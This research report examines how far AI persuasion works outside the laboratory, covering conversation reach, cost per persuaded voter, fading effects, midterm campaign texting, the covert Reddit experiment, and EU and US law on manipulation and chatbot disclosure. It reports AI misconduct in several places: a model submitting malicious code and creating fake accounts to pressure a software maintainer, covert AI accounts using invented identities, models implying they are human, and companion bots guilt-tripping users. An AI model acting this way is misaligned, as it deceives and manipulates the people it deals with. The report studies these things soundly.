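Experiments on AI persuasion usually begin with people who have already agreed to talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, an operator has to reach people and hold their attention before the chatbot can change their minds or get them to act. A change of opinion also has to last until it matters, for instance until election day. Operators lose people at each step, so a chatbot that is very persuasive in an experiment may still have little effect on a country.

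Most field evidence so far shows small effects, mainly because few people have a persuasive conversation with an AI. But the evidence is limited, and it comes from a period when few campaigns had tried chatbots.

### Ten million messages

Suppose a campaign invites 10 million people to discuss a petition with a chatbot, and 1% of them do. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, as in the second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the campaign gains 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.197 = 19,700 signatures. The total depends heavily on how many people talk to the chatbot:

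| Share who converse | Conversations | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,970 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 19,700 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 98,500 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 394,000 |

The number of conversations has more room to grow than the effect of each one, although doubling either would help equally. If 1% of people talked to the chatbot, the weakest of the eight strategies in that experiment would gain 16,200 signatures and the strongest 23,700. At that rate, even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would gain at most 100,000, about as many as the ordinary chatbot would gain if 5% of people talked to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer.

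A response rate of 1% is realistic for adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) placed an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent at least two messages. An exchange of that length can be much shorter than the seven-minute conversations in the petition experiments.

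The calculation also assumes that people who accept such an invitation respond like paid participants. Those who accept may be more sympathetic to the cause, which would make them easier to prompt to sign, but more of them might have signed without prompting.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

The estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, against $100 for traditional campaigning, comes from the same project by Chen and colleagues. In their experiment on immigration, a chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points a month later. They then worked out what it would cost to get people to watch a video or talk to a chatbot. These are the figures from their 2025 version, where the highest cost was $74:

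| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta advert for a chatbot, no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advert for a chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants from a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

With an effect of 5 points, one conversation in 20 produces an extra supporter. At $2.39 per conversation, each extra supporter costs about $48. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports the policy a month later, but who may not vote differently.

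The third column largely determines the result. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in their experiment, but that the video advert would keep only 1% of its effect, because real viewers pay less attention. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive. The lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

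Chen and colleagues called the calculation a bounding exercise. Its assumptions favour the chatbot, so it offers little support for the idea that AI has already made persuasion cheap. Newer models have outperformed campaign videos in later experiments, so they could reduce the cost. A chatbot with a 50% larger effect would cost $32 to $49 under the original assumptions.

Chatbot campaigns are also hard to expand. The survey platform had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot conversations with all of them would produce about 5,500 extra supporters. Showing the Meta advert, which invites people to chat, to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 supporters. The two kinds of advert produce almost the same number of supporters per person reached,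 because so few people who see the Meta advert go on to chat.

### Ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three studies of political opinion, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten). The table shows the effects among these people, compared with a neutral chat:

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
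|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of AI's effect remained. AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Similar shares of people returned from the AI and human groups, so dropouts are less likely to explain the difference between them.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only being polite to the researchers would not still report the new opinion months later. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points of opinion change that remained were real, but politeness could still explain some of the 11 points that disappeared.

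Much of the loss probably comes early, since GPT-4o's effect had fallen by more than half after a month in the 2025 *Science* study. The two studies used different models and issues, so together they give only a rough idea of how the effect fades.

How much this fading matters depends on the aim. An opinion formed a week before an election only has to last a week to affect the vote, and a petition signature still counts after the signer loses interest. AI's effect on giving was undetectable after four and a half months, but Save the Children kept the original donations. But a government that wanted lasting support for a policy would need to keep talking to people.

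### Assistants that people already use

An everyday assistant seems to overcome both limited reach and fading effects, because people open it without being invited and it can return to a subject week after week. Most studies of AI persuasion cannot test this because they measure a single conversation, as *Talk2AI* (2026) points out.

Velez and colleagues did test it, in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of it. One version argued against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

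Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert version shifted that share by 1 percentage point, within the margin of error, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

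The covert assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of users never saw a mention.

This lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of the version they were given. That is twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap may reflect how little the assistant said on the subject. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open one.

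Weekly surveys also showed no build-up of the effect with repetition over the eight weeks. The third of users whose earlier chats had suggested the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further than those of the bottom third. These are still very few conversations, so the experiment cannot show what dozens of long ones would do.

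A company could instruct its assistant to persuade more forcefully than the researchers did. They told their assistant to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, and they used a system prompt instead of training the model to persuade. Users still noticed some bias, and a more forceful assistant would be easier to notice.

Users also raise politics themselves, which gives an assistant their full attention. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These shares are tiny, but the total number of conversations is very large. Every 100 million would include 510,000 about elections or voting and 10,000 asking for a voting recommendation. People who bring up politics tend to be more engaged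 and harder to persuade, according to Velez and colleagues, though someone who asks for a recommendation may be an exception.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but thinks that getting people's attention is hard and changing their existing views is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of effective political persuasion by AI outside the laboratory. He bases much of his case on the American midterm elections of November 2026.

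Political campaigns used AI in adverts for the 2026 US midterms. By early September, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) had identified at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending on such adverts reached $187 million by the end of the elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republicans placed about 90% of these adverts.

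Tadepalli argues that if these adverts had worked, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. Even if the AI-generated videos did fail to persuade voters, that would not show that conversations with AI fail too.

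Text messages are a better test because they resemble the experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style and text thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use these records to plan later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel listened to.

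According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three of every 1,000 people contacted. At those rates, the 10 million messages in the petition example would produce 17,000 to 34,000 sustained conversations and between about 3,300 and 6,700 signatures. Even these figures may be too high, because people can exchange texts over an hour without paying much attention.

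This report comes from a single campaign and does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. But the reply rate is close to what Chen and colleagues found with their advert, so the attention problem is hard to dismiss.

One reply to the sceptics is that campaigns have only begun to use chatbots, but slow adoption can be only part of the explanation, because campaigns took up AI-generated video within a single election cycle. They may have adopted video faster because it gave them cheaper versions of adverts they already knew how to place, whereas chatbots needed voters to join a conversation. Some people in the texting industry told NPR that AI would be revolutionary, while others thought political texts were too limited and annoying for AI to make them effective.

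### The covert experiment on Reddit

Getting people's attention is less of a problem where they are already arguing. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion there without telling users. They posted well over a thousand AI-written comments from anonymous accounts, typically more than 200 words long.

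Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts changed people's minds more often than all but the top 2% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile of human arguments from the same forum. Linch takes the gap as a sign that experiments may underestimate what models can do. But the raters judged the quality of the arguments, and Chen and colleagues note that such judgements rarely match how much a message changes people's views.

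The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from these invented experiences rather than the arguments.

The experiment was unethical because the forum's users never agreed to take part and could not decline or withdraw. Some responded to stories of abuse that a machine had made up. By contrast, the researchers who promoted conspiracy theories in another experiment had obtained consent and corrected the false beliefs within minutes. After a public outcry, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said the Zurich researchers would not publish their findings.

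The evidence is therefore hard to check. It also comes from people who had asked to hear opposing views, and a user who publicly concedes a point may not have changed their mind for long. Still, the experiment shows that covert AI accounts can win arguments in a real forum. Tadepalli's survey of the evidence omits this result from its account of social media. Linch thinks the experiment's dishonesty adds to its value as evidence, because people who use AI to manipulate others will not follow ethical rules either.

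### Influence operations and what goes undetected

Covert campaigns run by governments have so far looked much less effective. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used its models. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

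The reports cover operations that OpenAI caught, which may be the clumsy ones. A skilled operator could run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier would see the conversations. A discussion published by Lawfare, an American national security outlet, describes leaked documents about GoLaxy, a company with ties to Chinese intelligence agencies. GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. The documents link the company to operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

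The documents are evidence of what GoLaxy built or planned, but they do not establish that it changed anyone's vote. According to the same discussion, the effect of such operations is very difficult to measure, and detection has become harder since social media companies cut the teams that looked for them. The UK AI Security Institute has found little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale, but expects this may change.

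Because detection is weak, the known cases may not be typical, but this is not evidence that undetected operations have succeeded. An operation that influenced many people would need a large audience, and posts with large audiences are visible even when nobody knows that AI wrote them. A small effect on a close election would be much easier to miss.

### When a few people are enough

Linch rates AI's general persuasive ability as somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, even though AI has beaten experts in typed debates. His definition includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what a whole community believes, so a chatbot that people ignore counts as a poor persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is once someone is listening, so both assessments can be right.

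The distinction matters less when the persuader needs to persuade only one person. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in a July 2026 test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted. Maintainers, bank staff and election officials all read messages from strangers as part of their work. A 1% reply rate protects a country from a mass campaign much better than it protects these people, because their jobs require them to reply.

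## Laws that prohibit manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate or deceive people and systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only if significant harm has resulted or is reasonably likely. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it covers only businesses dealing with consumers. A chatbot that cheats a customer is therefore much more likely to break the law than one that misleads a voter.

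### Dates, fines and enforcers

The two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine, the highest in the Act, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans under the EU's product safety system, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If a case involves more than one country, the national authority must inform the European Commission, which can decide whether the system is illegal.

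The Act leaves key terms undefined, so much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and issued the final version in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

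The bans apply to both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them professionally. An operator can therefore break the law by writing a manipulative system prompt for someone else's model, and the supplier can too if it could have foreseen the misuse and did not take feasible precautions. The bans also apply to free and open-source systems, as the European Commission points out. They exempt research done before a product's release, so scientists can still study how people respond to deceptive AI.

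In 2026, the EU added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December and carry the same maximum fine (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### Manipulative techniques, with or without intent

To apply Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, an authority has to establish that an AI system used a prohibited technique and that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also has to establish that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made as a result, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

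The Act names three kinds of technique:

- Subliminal techniques influence people outside their awareness, for example with images that flash by too quickly to notice.
- Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias, a psychological weakness or the person's circumstances.
- Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

A text chatbot cannot flash images, but it can misdirect people by drawing their attention to some content so that they overlook the rest, and the European Commission also counts this as subliminal. The chatbot that wrote at length about sponsored books and played down the others might therefore have used a subliminal technique. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which can include a guilt trip, so it is broader than the philosophical view that manipulation must be hidden.

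The European Commission argues that the ban can apply even if no person chose the manipulative techniques, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended to manipulate. It says a model can learn such techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from users. This reading would cover some of the accidental persuasion that worries Altman. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the supplier took suitable precautions. Similarly, it says a chatbot's factual errors usually do not count as deception if the supplier has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections.

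A court might reject the Commission's reading because it stretches the word "purposefully", and because the Commission itself wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, given the high fines. But the drafting history supports the Commission. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and legislators extended it to systems that merely have that effect. The extension would achieve little if an authority still had to prove intent.

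### Impaired decisions and lawful persuasion

The European Commission considers that people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the technique substantially reduces their ability to make one. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can look at a particular person if the manipulation was personalised. They can act before anyone makes a bad decision if scientific evidence and what is known about the system's real-world use indicate that it is capable of causing one.

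Randomised experiments can establish part of this. In the index-fund experiment, at least 29 in every 100 people who heard a chatbot promote the worse fund made a choice they would not have made without it, although nobody can tell which people these were. But a change in people's choices does not show that their judgement was impaired, because people also change their choices for good reasons. An authority would also need to show what the chatbot said or left out.

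The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, persuasion is open about its aims, provides relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Commission also says that persuasion benefits both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Mutual benefit is a poor test for politics and sales, where honest persuaders often want something that does not benefit the listener. But a practice that fails this test is not automatically illegal, because the authority must still establish that it meets every condition of the ban.

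Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and companies may generally use AI to match adverts to people's preferences. As an example of manipulation, the European Commission describes a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, though the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely. It makes sense not to treat personalisation alone as manipulation, because personal data has added little to persuasion in most experiments.

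### How much harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The EU AI Act does not say how serious it must be, so the European Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A bruise, for example, would not normally be serious enough.

Two of the Commission's examples show how the prohibition might apply to companion chatbots. The first chatbot makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide. The second is humanlike and makes users more engaged, but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. Only the first would meet the threshold. The two could look almost identical to a new user, so an authority would need evidence of how the chatbot affects users over months.

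The authority must also show a plausible link between the technique and the harm. It considers whether the supplier could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what precautions the supplier took. A supplier is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that the supplier knew nothing about. This is fair in principle, but it gives companies a defence, because people who come to serious harm after talking to a chatbot have often had other troubles, and a lawyer can attribute the harm to those.

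### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Significant harm must still be likely, but the authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, because these people are already less able to protect themselves.

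Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people. The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and can include people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. The system must also exploit the vulnerability, so one that accidentally disadvantages poor people does not automatically break the rule. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that exploits poverty by aiming adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods.

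The list omits loneliness because anyone can experience it, although a chatbot that exploited a lonely adult could still violate Article 5(1)(a). Gullibility and a craving for approval are not on the list either. A chatbot that learned to identify susceptible users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did in simulation, might therefore exploit the people who were easiest to influence without singling out any protected group.

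### A political chatbot that gets its facts right

Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells voters that it opposes a higher minimum wage, then makes 37 accurate claims in 14 minutes. It is open about its aim and its claims are true, so it closely matches the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. An authority could argue that the chatbot exploits a bias if voters are impressed merely by the number of claims, but no experiment has confirmed that they are.

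The authority would also struggle to identify significant harm. A voter who changes her mind about wages has not been injured or lost money. The European Commission mentions harm to society, but mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. The chatbot is almost certainly legal under Article 5.

A political chatbot that lies might be legal too. The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories used deception, but believing that the moon landing was faked does not injure the believer. A lie that persuaded people to refuse urgent medical treatment would be different. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a similar gap in political targeting, where profiling might have a "significant effect" (a term from the EU's data protection law) on voters without causing them significant harm.

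### A companion that makes a teenager feel guilty

A lonely 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Whenever she says goodnight, it tells her it will be hurt and alone if she leaves, and she often stays for another hour.

An authority would probably apply Article 5(1)(b) because of her age. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which a humanlike system fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they keep using it.

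Significant harm would be harder to establish. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues provides little evidence about a teenager who has confided in a chatbot for months, because its participants were adults who had only just started using theirs. One late night would not be significant harm, but months of lost sleep, abandoned friendships or self-harm could be. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and it recommends caution when the evidence about vulnerable people is uncertain.

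If the company's records showed that thousands of young users tried to leave, received guilt-inducing replies and stayed up late night after night, the authority would have a strong argument that serious harm was likely. If the user were a lonely 30-year-old, the authority would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and also show that the guilt substantially impaired his ability to decide.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris for its report *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The report found EU law promising but limited in practice against designs that cause dependency.

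### An investment bot with a hidden commission

An investment bot falsely tells a customer that a fund will close to new investors at midnight, and does not mention that its operator earns a commission if she buys.

This is deceptive. The customer cannot make an informed decision, because she does not know that she can wait or that the adviser stands to gain from the sale.

Whether the bot violates Article 5(1)(a) therefore depends mostly on how much money the customer loses. Putting €20,000 of retirement savings into a worthless fund would cause her significant financial harm, but paying €40 more in fees than she would have elsewhere probably would not. An operator who aimed the bot at older people with declining memories, or at people deep in debt, could instead violate Article 5(1)(b), and a smaller loss might be enough.

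### What consumer law adds

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading and aggressive conduct by businesses towards consumers. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise take. It does not have to show significant harm or that anyone changed their behaviour. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if the way a business presents it distorts the consumer's decision. The directive also lists practices that are always illegal.

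Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban excludes practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers, and it applies only to services that store users' content and distribute it to the public. It probably doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot, although it might cover an app that publishes characters created by its users.

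In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company also broke a more specific rule. It also has no authority over banks.

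Applied to the three cases, these laws would probably work as follows:

| Case | EU consumer directive | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate political chatbot | Does not apply, because the chatbot sells nothing | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| Companion that uses guilt | Probably applies, if staying in the app counts as a transactional decision | Uncertain, because emotional harm alone is rarely enough |
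| Investment bot | Applies, because the directive always bans false deadlines that rush a purchase | Applies as deception, unless a bank runs the bot |

Consumer law is therefore the easier way to stop the investment bot, even if each customer loses only a little. It does not help against political persuasion, whether honest or not.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the consumer directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would ban any business from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which would remove the main gaps in Article 25. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The proposal is not yet law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member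 states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

Two definitions in the proposal would matter for companion chatbots. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, which would remove one of the doubts about the teenager's case. The proposal would also recognise that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, including a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgement. A severely lonely adult might qualify as vulnerable under this definition, even though the AI Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability.

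A button that hides the way to cancel a subscription is certainly part of an "interface", but it is less clear whether a chatbot's words are. Unless legislators settle the question first, a court would have to decide whether the term covers a reply that makes a user feel guilty for leaving.

The proposal would also ban adverts based on profiling, but only if a business is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment went further and would have banned personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new bans but objects that the proposal still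 leaves too much for users to do. The evidence on sponsored books supports this objection, since most people did not notice that they were being steered.

### The dispute over the harm threshold

Many objections to Article 5 concern its requirement of significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective. Psychological harm is especially hard to prove because it develops slowly, in private conversations, and often in people who were already struggling.

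Defenders of the threshold can reply that the law requires harm only to be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt, using complaints, the company's own records and experiments on milder effects. This reply is convincing when the danger is obvious, as with a chatbot that encourages a child to do something physically dangerous, but less so for rare harms, which experiments would probably miss and the company could dismiss as coincidences.

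Another objection is that small harms to many people may escape the ban. If the investment bot costs 200,000 customers €40 each, they lose €8 million in total, but none of them loses very much. The European Commission's guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

Consumer law can cover manipulation that costs each person only a little money. The EU's consumer directive has no harm threshold, and the FTC accepted in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. But an assistant that slightly shifts the political views of millions of people is not covered, because consumer law does not apply and no single user suffers significant harm.

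Closing that gap with a general ban would be risky. Without the harm requirement, Article 5(1)(a) could catch a chatbot that uses hidden cues to help people stop smoking, or a training exercise that sends employees fake phishing messages. The European Commission gives both as examples of manipulation that the present ban allows. Authorities would also have to recognise manipulation from the method alone, although experts and laypeople could not agree on the difficult examples that Akbulut and colleagues gave them. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover might make its chatbot avoid arguing with anyone, including people who believe false conspiracy theories. Governments would gain the power to decide which political messages were manipulative.

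Supporters of broader rules can answer that legislators could ban specific conduct without requiring proof of harm, rather than ban manipulation in general. The consumer directive does this with false deadlines. The 2026 ban on sexual images works the same way, because an authority does not have to show that the images changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. This is the best answer to the fear of overreach. Legislators can drop the harm requirement when they can describe the wrongful conduct precisely, but the requirement protects legitimate persuasion when they have only a vague word such as "manipulative".

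Lists of banned conduct become outdated, and a model may find tactics that nobody thought to list. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add deceptive designs to the list without a new law, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. Some steering would still be hard to describe in a rule. A ban on false scarcity is easy to write, but a ban on a chatbot selling sponsored books by sounding unenthusiastic about all the others is much harder.

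## Disclosure duties and rules for companions and political messages

General bans on manipulation are hard to apply, so legislators have also written narrower rules for particular settings. Some require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, some restrict companion chatbots, and some require political advertisers to say who is paying. Disclosure is easy to check, but experiments suggest that it does little to weaken persuasion. The newest companion laws also restrict what a chatbot may say and do. In the United States, those restrictions mostly protect children, and some may violate the constitutional right to free speech.

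### The duty to identify an AI

Most of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, although the EU delayed other parts of the Act that year, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that suppliers of chatbots and virtual assistants must make sure people know, by the start of the first conversation, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Suppliers need not repeat the disclosure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

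Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish AI-written articles without a label if its staff reviewed them and it took editorial responsibility.

American rules vary by state. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law is narrower than Article 50 because it requires intent. It also defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it may not cover the bots that texted voters in 2026. In Utah, a business must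 say it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks.

A duty to tell users who ask that they are talking to an AI works only if the chatbot answers honestly. In the DarkBench tests, older models often implied that they were people, though the results do not show how often a current chatbot would lie to someone who sincerely asked. An operator can also use the system prompt to give a model a human name and life story. A notice displayed by the app is more reliable because it does not depend on the model.

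### What a label changes

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

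On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). A small effect is possible, but the label is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the message's influence. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed an AI was the author.

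The label described the model as an expert, which may have impressed readers more than a legal notice would. The data date from July 2024, and the experiment used single messages instead of conversations. But other experiments suggest the result applies more widely. An AI label did not make sycophantic advice less influential, and participants in the conspiracy and election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so the effects measured there occurred despite disclosure.

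Some studies do find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people disliked vaccine messages when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. In another, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. Both studies measured what people thought of the messages, not whether the messages changed their minds. In a third study, which offers stronger evidence, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. Labelling the source removed that advantage, but it does not seem to have made people less willing to follow the model's advice than the lawyer's.

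The case for disclosure holds even if labels don't make messages less persuasive, because a person who thinks she is confiding in another human has been deceived, whether or not it changes her decisions. A disclosure rule would have prohibited the covert accounts in the Reddit experiment for that reason. A label also lets people decline to talk to a machine. Experiments don't measure this effect if they recruit people who have already agreed to take part.

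### Which chatbots count as companions

Companion chatbot laws add duties for systems that people may come to treat as friends or partners. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. California and New York have each passed two laws, and China's national rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

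| Law | Notices that the user is talking to an AI | Duties if a user may be suicidal | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; also every three hours for known minors | Refer the user to crisis services | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law (most duties start in July 2027) | Repeated during long conversations with children | If the threat is imminent, alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a helpline | Up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation; injured children can sue |
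| New York, 2025 law (in force since November 2025) | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Detect the risk and refer the user to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law (starts in January 2027) | No suggestion to minors that the chatbot is human or alive | No content for minors that promotes or facilitates suicide | Up to $25,000 per violation |
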